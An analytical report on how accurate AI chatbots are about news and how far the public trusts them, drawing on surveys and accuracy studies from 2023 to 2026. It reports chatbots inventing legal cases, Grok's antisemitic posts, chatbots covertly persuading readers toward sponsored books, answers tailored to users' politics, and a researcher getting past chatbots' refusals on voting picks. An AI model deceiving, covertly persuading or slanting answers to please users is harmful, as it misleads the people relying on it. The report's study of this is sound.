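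The journalists also recorded minor inaccuracies, which allows a rough comparison with newspapers. Adding minor and significant cases on the main accuracy question for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in that order, gives:

*answers with any inaccuracy = (349 + 306 + 338 + 311) ÷ 2,709 ≈ 48%*

This happens to match the 48% of American newspaper stories in which Maier's sources found a factual error, but it does not show that newspapers and AI assistants are equally accurate. People in the stories judged the newspapers, while journalists at competing organisations judged the AI assistants, and a news story is often longer than a chatbot's reply. Serious errors may also be more common in AI answers, given the 20% here and the 3.4% in the small Irish study, though the two studies defined "serious" differently.

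AI answers showed signs of improvement. In a similar BBC check on answers from December 2024, 51% had a significant issue, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that 14-point fall is larger than sampling error, but the fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, is not. The BBC tested paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which if anything makes the improvement more impressive.

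### Checks in 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims that are spreading online. They repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, as NewsGuard (2025) reported. The rise owes much to chatbots answering more questions. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they did answer, the rate of false claims was:

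*2024: 18 ÷ 69 ≈ 26%; 2025: 35 ÷ 100 = 35%*

On the questions they attempted, the chatbots got worse by about nine points, not 17. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported the next figure, just over 28% for January, but NewsGuard had added an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek, and tested them on different claims.

Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. In results published in May 2026, about 30% of answers contained a factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The company judged the answers with AI systems it had adjusted to agree with human experts, so the ranking depends partly on how well it adjusted them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an error rate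 of nearly 36% for questions about elections.

| Answers collected | Chatbots | Who judged | Fault counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | BBC journalists | Any significant issue | 51% |
| May–June 2025 | The same four, in free versions | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Any significant issue | 45% |
| August 2025 | Ten, including ChatGPT-5 | NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim | 35% |
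| January 2026 | Eleven, including ChatGPT-5.2 | NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim | Over 28% |
| Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Forum AI's adjusted AI judges | Any factual error | About 30% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions, faults and judges all differ. Each also describes models that companies soon replaced.

Academics have tried to keep up by testing faster. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 questions from BBC reports and asked them on the day the reports appeared, from 9 to 22 February 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4. The news came from six of the BBC's regional services, including the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish ones. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports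 large differences in accuracy between regions, and poor results when the questions were flawed. The researchers do not work for a news organisation, but they took their answer key from the BBC, so a chatbot that repeated a BBC mistake would have been marked correct.

Results depend heavily on which questions a checker chooses. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published two very different sets of results in 2026. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published corrections. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers assessed repeated answers, gathered over ten weeks, to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.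 The most common weaknesses included outdated figures and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere.

The American radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than both search engines and the AI summaries above search results. NPR had also taken part in the broadcasters' study, so its stake did not determine the result. Thirty questions on state propaganda are too few to rank search engines and chatbots on ordinary news.

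AI companies also test their own models. On Google's FACTS benchmark, released in December 2025, even the best models got facts wrong about one time in three, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The article cautioned that Google was grading its own products as well as its rivals'. The benchmark's questions are meant to be hard, so this rate would overstate the errors in everyday use.

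### Trust beside accuracy for each medium

The table lists a trust survey figure for each medium next to the best available evidence of its accuracy. The trust figures are shares of people, so subtracting one column from the other would not show how far trust departs from accuracy.

The accuracy cells for broadcasting, search engines and social media are guesses. Television and radio journalists often use the same news agency reports as newspapers, so their error rate is probably similar. A search engine's ordinary results can only be as accurate as the pages it ranks, and nobody has measured a representative sample of those. Social media posts are probably less accurate than newspaper stories because most have no editor, but the mix varies so much between users that a single rate may not mean much.

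| Medium | Trust | Accuracy | Basis for the accuracy cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 39% of Americans said news organisations get the facts straight, 2003 | 48% of stories had a factual error, 2002–03 | Measured by people cited in the stories |
| Television and radio | 14% of Americans had high confidence in television news, 2026 | Similar to newspapers | Guess |
| Wikipedia | 64% of Britons trusted its authors, 2014 | About four errors per science entry, against three in Britannica, 2005 | Measured by experts, nine years before the survey |
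| Search engines | 66% of American searchers called them fair and unbiased, 2012 | Similar to the pages they list | Guess |
| Social media | 38% of Americans had at least some trust in its information, 2026 | Worse than newspapers | Guess |
| AI answers | Just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI summaries to be accurate, 2025 | 20% of news answers had a significant inaccuracy, 2025 | Measured by public broadcasters' journalists |

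## Trust in AI answers from 2023 to 2026

Surveys of trust in AI answers go back only a few years, and most cover a single date. Use is better documented and has multiplied since 2023, while responses to the few trust questions that pollsters have repeated have changed little.

### Growth in use

The Reuters Institute runs the longest international survey series on AI answers, separate from its Digital News Report. Since 2024 it has questioned about 2,000 people a year in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that use of chatbots and similar tools was growing about three times as fast as internet use did at first. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) covers the third round, which added Australia, Finland and Norway. Simon, who co-wrote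 the 2026 report, summarised its results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI tool in the past week, six countries | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used one to get information, six countries | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used one to get news, six countries | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, US | No reading | 22% | 21% |
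| Have at least some trust in AI search summaries, among Americans who have seen them | No reading | 53% | 58% |

Like the Digital News Report, this survey uses online panels, which overrepresent educated and politically active people. The levels it reports are therefore probably too high, but the growth is more dependable because the method stayed the same.

AI use is growing in the United States, but surveys differ on how common it is. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 49% of Americans used an AI tool weekly in 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) put weekly use at 65% that May, up from 52% in early 2025. In a Pew survey that February, only 49% said they used chatbots at all (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Pew's figure was 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), but Pew changed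 its question in between, so the size of that rise is approximate. The estimates may differ partly because people disagree about whether a summary above search results or an assistant built into a phone counts as using AI.

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, more than double the share in 2023, when Pew first asked.

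Few people use chatbots for news. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of American adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% were asking chatbots for election information before that year's midterms. The Digital News Report found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across its markets but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). The increase Pew found may partly reflect occasional use, which a question about the past week would miss.

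### Trust questions that pollsters have repeated

Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked Americans twice how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI. The share who answered "almost all" or "most" of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. The share who answered "hardly ever" went from 24% to 27%. Neither change is large enough to mean much.

Over the same eleven months, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Opinion of AI in general became much worse. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. People's view of AI's answers therefore did not change in line with either their use of AI or their fears about it.

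In August 2026, 58% of Americans who had seen AI search summaries had at least some trust in the information, up from 53% in 2025, according to Pew. These figures come from a report on Pew's results in Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter written with AI and checked by an editor. Pew surveyed 5,166 adults in 2026, most of whom had seen the summaries. If its 2025 sample was similar, sampling error is unlikely to explain the five-point rise.

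A real rise may still have little to do with AI. Pew also found that trust in national news organisations rose six points between September 2025 and September 2026, while trust in social media rose one. Using national news as the comparison series, as in the case of Dan Rather, gives:

*change particular to AI summaries = (58 − 53) − (62 − 56) = −1 point*

Using social media as the comparison gives +4. The better comparison depends on why trust in news rose, which nobody has established. The audience for AI summaries also changed. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults saw them often, up from 45%, so the people answering the trust question in 2026 included many who had rarely seen one the year before.

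AP-NORC (2026) also found that 49% of Americans had little or no confidence in the accuracy of chatbots and AI search results in July and August 2026, a somewhat smaller share than in 2024. Trust in the federal government's information about inflation fell from 26% to 18% over the same period, so Americans had not become more trusting of every source.

### Whether using AI makes people trust it

People who use AI more also trust it more. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 Americans in November 2025 how much they trusted information provided by AI. Half had "a lot" or "some" trust. The share was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among those who had never used it. NORC concluded that familiarity appears to build confidence.

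The opposite explanation is that people who already trust AI are the first to take it up. A single survey cannot separate the two, but NORC's figures allow a rough test, because it measured use in April 2025 as well. At that time 14% used AI daily, 12% weekly and 23% occasionally, and 51% never did. If each group had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, overall trust would have been:

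*trust in April = 0.14 × 80% + 0.12 × 73% + 0.23 × 56% + 0.51 × 20% ≈ 43%*

So if new users became as trusting as existing ones, and nothing else changed, trust should have risen about seven points in seven months, from 43% to 50%. Quinnipiac's question, first asked in the same April, showed no rise by the following March. This suggests that much of the difference in trust between users and non-users existed before the users started using AI. Experience may also have raised newcomers' trust while bad publicity lowered everyone else's. The two pollsters used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

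Knowledge has a mixed relationship with trust in AI. In NORC's survey, 61% of graduates had at least some trust in AI information, compared with 41% of people with no education beyond high school, though this could be because graduates use AI more. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey tested people's knowledge of AI with true-or-false questions. According to a summary on the research notes site fg-zettelkasten, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), people who scored higher trusted AI slightly less after the researchers controlled for awareness of AI tools, apparently because they knew more about AI's limitations.

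### How high trust is

In polls taken within a year of each other, the share of Americans who trust information from AI ranged from about a fifth to more than two-thirds. Much of the difference comes from whether pollsters count the middle answer as trust.

| Poll | Answers counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | "Most" or "almost all" of the time | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | The above plus "only some of the time" | 70% |
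| NORC, November 2025 | "A lot" or "some" trust | 50% |
| Pew, August 2026 | At least some trust, among people who have seen AI search summaries | 58% |

Headlines about widespread distrust and others about widespread trust could therefore describe the same public. In all these polls, few people gave the most trusting answer. Only 5% told NORC they had a lot of trust, and 3% told Quinnipiac they could trust AI almost all of the time.

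Pew's 58% covers only people who have seen AI summaries. About 83% of adults said they came across them at least rarely, so roughly 48% of all adults have seen them and have some trust in them. That would put AI summaries between national news organisations, at 62%, and social media, at 38%. The 48% is a minimum, because some people who have not seen a summary might also trust one.

The Digital News Report gives a lower figure for news. In 2026, 20% of people across its markets trusted news from AI chatbots, about the same as the 22% who trusted news on social media and well below the 32% for search engines. But 44% of chatbot users trusted it, against 17% of non-users, the Reuters Institute found. The three figures fit together if the "users" are the 10% who get news from chatbots each week:

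*overall trust = 0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%*

The overall figure therefore mostly reflects the opinions of people who do not use chatbots for news. It is weak evidence of what people who read chatbots' answers think of them, and many of the 83% of non-users who did not express trust may have had no view.

Trust among users looks even higher in the institute's other survey. Simon reports that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers in its 2026 round, which covered nine countries. Part of the gap between that figure and the Digital News Report's 44% may come from the countries surveyed, since the Digital News Report covers 48 markets. The rest probably comes from the difference in what respondents were judging. People asked about answers they requested can think of particular replies that seemed useful, whereas "news from AI chatbots" also covers answers other people receive.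 For much the same reason, Americans rated "the news media" far below the outlets they used themselves.

### Why people use AI

People say they use AI more for convenience than for reliability. In the nine-country survey, 64% said they used it because it gave faster and easier answers, and 56% because they could ask questions in ordinary language and follow them up. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Most users still trusted the answers they got, including 75% of those who had asked factual questions and 76% of those who had asked for advice.

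These findings are compatible because the 21% measures whether people consider AI more reliable than the alternatives, while the 75% measures whether they consider it reliable enough. A man who wants to know how long to boil an egg may trust a chatbot, a cookbook and his mother equally, and choose the chatbot because it is quickest. But speed would give him little reason to use it if he did not trust its answers at all.

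Distrust keeps some Americans from using chatbots, but lack of interest is a more common reason. Six in ten non-users told Pew it was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

Trust seems to matter more for news. People who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, and countries where more people trust chatbots for news also have more people using them for it. The link across countries is considerably weaker for social media. The Reuters Institute's explanation is that people have to decide to ask a chatbot about the news but often come across news on social media by accident. These correlations cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust, and a country's general attitude to technology could produce both.

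AI search summaries resemble social media in that people see them without asking for them. Trust should therefore predict exposure to summaries much less well than it predicts chatbot use, though nobody appears to have compared the two. In the nine-country survey, 57% of people had seen or engaged with a summary in the past week.

People who get news from chatbots also use them for things a newspaper cannot easily do. Across 45 markets, 42% of these users had asked a follow-up question about a story, and 33% had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was. Checking reliability ranked high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Turkey and Hong Kong, where press freedom is poor. People who do this use AI answers to judge other media, so a chatbot's mistake could lead them to reject an accurate newspaper or believe a bad one.

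Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots think they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. According to Plainspoke, 29% of chatbot news users find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% are not sure. People who notice some mistakes may still miss others, and in the experiments on reliance, people without feedback were poor at noticing errors.

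Some people also rely on AI more than they would like. Among the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 51% had at least sometimes felt they were being lazy, and 22% had felt manipulated. A question about trust would not reveal that people regret these habits.

### Public failures and their effect on the polls

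In 2023 two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a reply confirming that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June, and courts in several countries have since caught other lawyers making the same mistake.

In May 2024, days after Google introduced AI Overviews to American users, people shared screenshots of summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The advice came from a joke on the discussion site Reddit and an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google acknowledged the errors and restricted when the summaries would appear.

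In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Its maker, xAI, apologised.

No repeated survey question about trust in AI information began before 2024, so none measured trust before the Avianca case. Pew first asked about search summaries in 2025, more than a year after Google's answers about glue and rocks. AP-NORC's two readings, in 2024 and 2026, are too far apart to isolate the effect of any one event. The surveys show only that the first two failures did not stop people from using AI, since weekly use in the Reuters Institute's six countries almost doubled in the year after Google's errors.

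The effect of Grok's posts on trust is easier to test, because Quinnipiac polled people three months before the posts and eight months after. Trust hardly changed between the two polls. The test is still weak, because the question covered all AI-generated information and few people used Grok. Pew's survey the following February found that about one in ten adults or fewer used it. Even if all of them had lost trust, the overall figure might have moved only a few points, and other AI news could have hidden that change.

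The Reuters Institute asked about trust in individual products in 2025, but its interviews ran from 5 June to 15 July, so most probably took place before Grok's posts on 8 July. Most products outside the top four, including Grok, were each trusted by fewer than 10% of people, largely because few people had heard of them. Trust that low has little room to fall in a poll, as was the case with the British tabloids in 2011.

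Bad publicity continued in August 2026, when the charity Full Fact reported that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims it had already corrected. Pew's survey at the end of that month found trust in search summaries higher than a year before, but it was too soon to measure much of any reaction to Full Fact's findings. The report also probably reached fewer people than the jokes about pizza.

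None of these failures produced a visible fall in trust, but this is poor evidence that failures do no harm, because only Grok's had polls both before and after it. To detect any damage, a pollster would have needed to ask about the product by name a few weeks before and after the failure. Gallup did something similar when it repeated a question about news accuracy before and after Jayson Blair's resignation. Companies that track their own reputations may have such figures, but they have little reason to publish bad ones.

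### Answers, products and companies

A person can trust an answer, distrust the chatbot that produced it, and distrust the company that built the chatbot even more. Most surveys measure trust in only one of these, so comparisons between surveys need care.

In 2025, 29% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini, and 12% each trusted Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. These shares include people who had never heard of the product, so the ranking partly reflects how well known each one is. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the countries, with Britain the exception. Among people who had seen AI answers in search results, 50% trusted them. That is a higher share than for any of the products, but it leaves out the people least familiar with AI. Many also said they checked answers on health or politics elsewhere, so their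 trust depended on what was at stake.

Americans trust AI companies less than they trust AI answers. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 5% thought that people or organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, while 21% trusted AI information most or almost all of the time. Both Quinnipiac figures come from the same people on the same date, but the comparison is weakened because 46% said they did not know enough to judge who was leading development, whereas few people lack an opinion about the answers.

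Opinion of AI's leaders has also worsened, while trust in the information AI provides has stayed level. The share of people who thought these leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share without an opinion fell from 54% to 46%. People who formed an opinion during that period seem to have formed a negative one.

Americans seem to trust AI companies less than AI tools, but the survey questions about each measure different things. A question about "responsible" development brings to mind jobs, privacy and safety, and a company could fail on all three and still sell a chatbot that answers factual questions correctly. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, by contrast, people across nine countries were optimistic about AI companies' own use of AI but pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media companies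 and the news media, according to fg-zettelkasten's summary notes.

In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties hardly differed. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI rose 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Party loyalty to the president probably explains the change in views of regulation. It may also explain part of the change in views of the companies, if Democrats have come to associate them with the Trump administration.

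Young adults are the clearest example of a group that trusts AI's answers but worries about the technology. In NORC's survey, 55% of people under 30 trusted AI information at least somewhat, tied for the highest share of any age group. Pew found that young adults were also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them and society.

The best evidence that one person can hold both views comes from people who use chatbots for health information. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that nearly all of these users considered the information at least somewhat helpful, but they were divided over whether they were comfortable sharing their own health details with a chatbot. People can find information helpful without believing it is accurate, and some hesitate to tell even a doctor everything. Still, many of these users seem to value the answers without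 trusting whoever receives their questions.

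## How trust in AI answers may change

Pollsters have tracked trust in AI answers for only a year or two, which is too short a period to project the trend to 2030. The longer records for older media suggest four patterns that trust in AI answers could follow.

### Four patterns from older media

| Pattern | Example | What fits AI answers | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fall from a high level | Trust in the American mass media: 72% in 1976, 28% in 2025 | Users' trust is high enough to fall a long way | The public as a whole has never trusted AI much |
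| Plateau | American searchers who called search engines fair: 68% in 2004, 66% in 2012 | Trust hardly changed in 2025–26 while use grew | Most searchers trusted search engines from the first survey |
| Low trust with heavy use | Americans with at least some trust in social media information: 34% in 2016, 38% in 2026 | People value AI for convenience and distrust the companies | Most users say they trust the answers |
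| Slow climb | Britons who trusted Wikipedia's authors: 64% in 2014, with no earlier figure | Some error rates are falling | Users often can't tell whether an answer is right |

Trust in the American press and broadcasters began to fall from a level that AI answers have reached only among their own users. A long decline in trust in AI answers is therefore more likely to start after most people use them. It would probably also need a cause like the one Ladd found for the press, where party leaders gained by discrediting it.

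Trust in search engines and trust in social media have both stayed roughly flat, at different levels. If trust in AI answers followed either pattern, it would also stay roughly flat, but its level would depend on which pattern it followed. For news, people trust chatbots about as little as social media and much less than search engines. Opinion of AI companies also resembles the social media pattern. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that Americans disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Many Americans still used AI regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting.

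Wikipedia is the weakest precedent, because nobody measured where its climb began.

### How growth in use could raise average trust

Overall trust could rise simply because more people become users. In the 2026 Digital News Report, chatbot news had the trust of 44% of its users and 17% of everyone else, or 20% overall. If use rose from about 10% to 40% and each group's trust stayed the same, the average would be:

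*overall trust = 0.40 × 44% + 0.60 × 17% ≈ 28%*

Some individuals would have become more trusting, even though the level of trust within each group would not have risen. For users' trust to stay at 44%, 27 in every 100 new users would have to start trusting chatbot news when they took it up. If nobody changed their mind, overall trust would stay at 20% however many people became users. The table shows three cases, assuming new users are a random selection of today's non-users.

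| Trust among new users | Overall trust at 40% use | Trust among all users |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, the same as present users | 28% | 44% |
| About 30%, halfway | 24% | 34% |
| 17%, unchanged | 20% | 24% |

In the last case, news outlets could report that users' trust in chatbots had almost halved, even though every person had given the same answer as before.

Late adopters may well be less trusting than early ones. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who were extremely interested in news used chatbots to get it, compared with 7% of those who were not very interested. Someone who starts in 2029 because a new phone opens a chatbot by default has chosen it less deliberately. Differences between countries also suggest this. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reported that 6% of people in Britain trusted AI answers for news and 4% used chatbots to get it, so new users there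 would come from a much more sceptical public. The earlier comparison of NORC's and Quinnipiac's polls also suggested that many AI users trusted AI before they started using it.

Use may not reach 40% by 2030 either. It rose from 7% to 10% in the past year. Adding three points a year would give 22% in 2030, while growing by the same proportion every year would give:

*use in 2030 = 10% × (10 ÷ 7)⁴ ≈ 42%*

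At 22% use, overall trust would reach only about 23% even if new users became as trusting as present ones.

### One reply, adapted to the user

Several features of AI answers have no close parallel in older media, so the four patterns are less reliable guides to how trust in them will change. A page of search results often shows that sources disagree, while a chatbot usually merges its sources into one reply, so users see fewer contradictions and have less reason to doubt it. That could keep trust steady even if the answers were often wrong.

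Users can also ignore the sources. In Britain 1% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original news, and even in South Korea, where people use chatbots more, only 8% did. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), from AOP, a trade body for online publishers, reported that users were more likely to accept an AI answer without clicking when it cited a source they trusted. Publishers have an interest in that finding, but it fits the experiment in which references raised trust whether or not they were good. If chatbots gain trust by citing newspapers and broadcasters, a further fall in trust in news could eventually lower trust in AI answers too.

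Chatbots can also adapt a reply to what they remember about the person asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study for the Algorithms+Elections Project, measured this just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The study recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user asked the same political questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much replies varied by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

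With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Some answers changed far more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on. Only two of 576 answers about how to vote included such a recommendation. The results are preliminary, and the average shift is too small to matter much in any one conversation.

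Tailoring could still help chatbots keep trust that newspapers lose. Readers from both parties see the same front page, and those who dislike its slant lose trust in the paper. If a chatbot leans slightly towards each user's views, both sides may find it fair and keep trusting it even as its answers become less trustworthy.

### Faster gains in accuracy

In the BBC's checks, the share of AI answers with a significant issue fell by 14 percentage points in about six months, whereas American newspapers' rate of factual errors barely changed in almost seventy years. This improvement is the strongest reason to expect trust in AI answers to rise.

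However, people can credit an AI system with improving only if they find out whether its answers were right. They soon learn whether a shop was open or a recipe worked, but may never learn whether a summary of a tax proposal was correct, so trust may rise first for everyday questions. People may also ask harder questions as the systems improve, and so keep running into mistakes. Gains have also been uneven. In October 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides and found that they sometimes invented electoral races or misidentified candidates.

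### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would be labelled, appear apart from the answer and never influence it. Ads could not run near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

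Kitson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the search marketing firm SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads in ChatGPT on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google can place ads inside its AI summaries in some markets, while Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of them.

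Six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures. Six weeks is a short time, but the claim is believable because search engines kept their reputation for fairness through years of showing paid results.

Advertising could do more harm if it moved into the conversation itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with zero for readers who noticed no promotion.

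| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

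Putting a book first made little difference, while persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen with ordinary search. Labels did not reduce the higher rate by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and again offered readers a dollar in place of the book. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their choice fell by about five points from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their mind.

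Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site citing Reuters, reported that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. ChatGPT's current ads do not work this way. If such agents try to persuade users, few may notice, and people don't lose trust over something they haven't noticed. Advertising is therefore more likely to make people trust AI answers too much than to reduce their trust, unless someone exposes a hidden scheme.

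Chatbots could also face a privacy scandal. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, examined 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company and three passed on readable pieces of conversations. Such a scandal might barely affect trust in chatbots' answers, just as the Cambridge Analytica scandal did no lasting harm to trust in what people read on social media.

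### Chatbots and party politics

Partisan splits greatly damaged trust in American news, and something similar could happen to chatbots. Convovo, a studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked the models behind Grok and ChatGPT whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, requiring a single name for each. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Grok chose the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

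OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for software developers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps refused to choose. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Parikh later got round their refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. The Princeton audit suggests that ordinary users seldom do that, so the test shows leanings in the models more than slant in everyday answers. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes another analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others.

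People may judge a chatbot by its owner without checking its answers, just as some Democrats may have judged CBS News by its owner. In 26 countries, 70% of people told the Reuters Institute that media owners had too much influence on the news, and 59% said the same of advertisers, according to GIJN. Grok is the chatbot most likely to divide Democrats and Republicans, because it belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies and has a public record of political controversy.

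So far, voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In a September poll by the New York Times and Siena, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead. Its respondents were almost evenly split on AI itself, with 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinions that change so quickly are probably not yet tied to party loyalty.

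A partisan split is therefore more likely over particular chatbots than over AI answers in general. Republicans and Democrats might trust different chatbots, as they trust different news outlets. Average trust in AI answers could then stay level despite this split, unless survey respondents asked about "AI" began to think of the chatbot they disliked.

### Published forecasts and how they did

In December 2025 Felix Simon predicted that use of AI "as an information gateway will only rise further" in 2026. Weekly use for getting information did rise, by 14 points in the six countries he and his colleagues survey, and Pew independently found growth in the use of chatbots for news. The prediction was fairly safe, since the figure had more than doubled the year before and Simon didn't say how much further it would rise. His article also argued that use would keep growing even if the AI investment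 bubble burst, according to AllMind's *The AI bubble may pop. People’s use of AI for information won’t*. The growth in 2026 doesn't test that claim, since only a crash could.

Gina Chua of the news site Semafor, one of 17 experts whose forecasts iMEdD Lab summarised, expected people to use chatbots more while still worrying about errors. Use did grow, and most Americans who get news from chatbots still think they sometimes see errors there.

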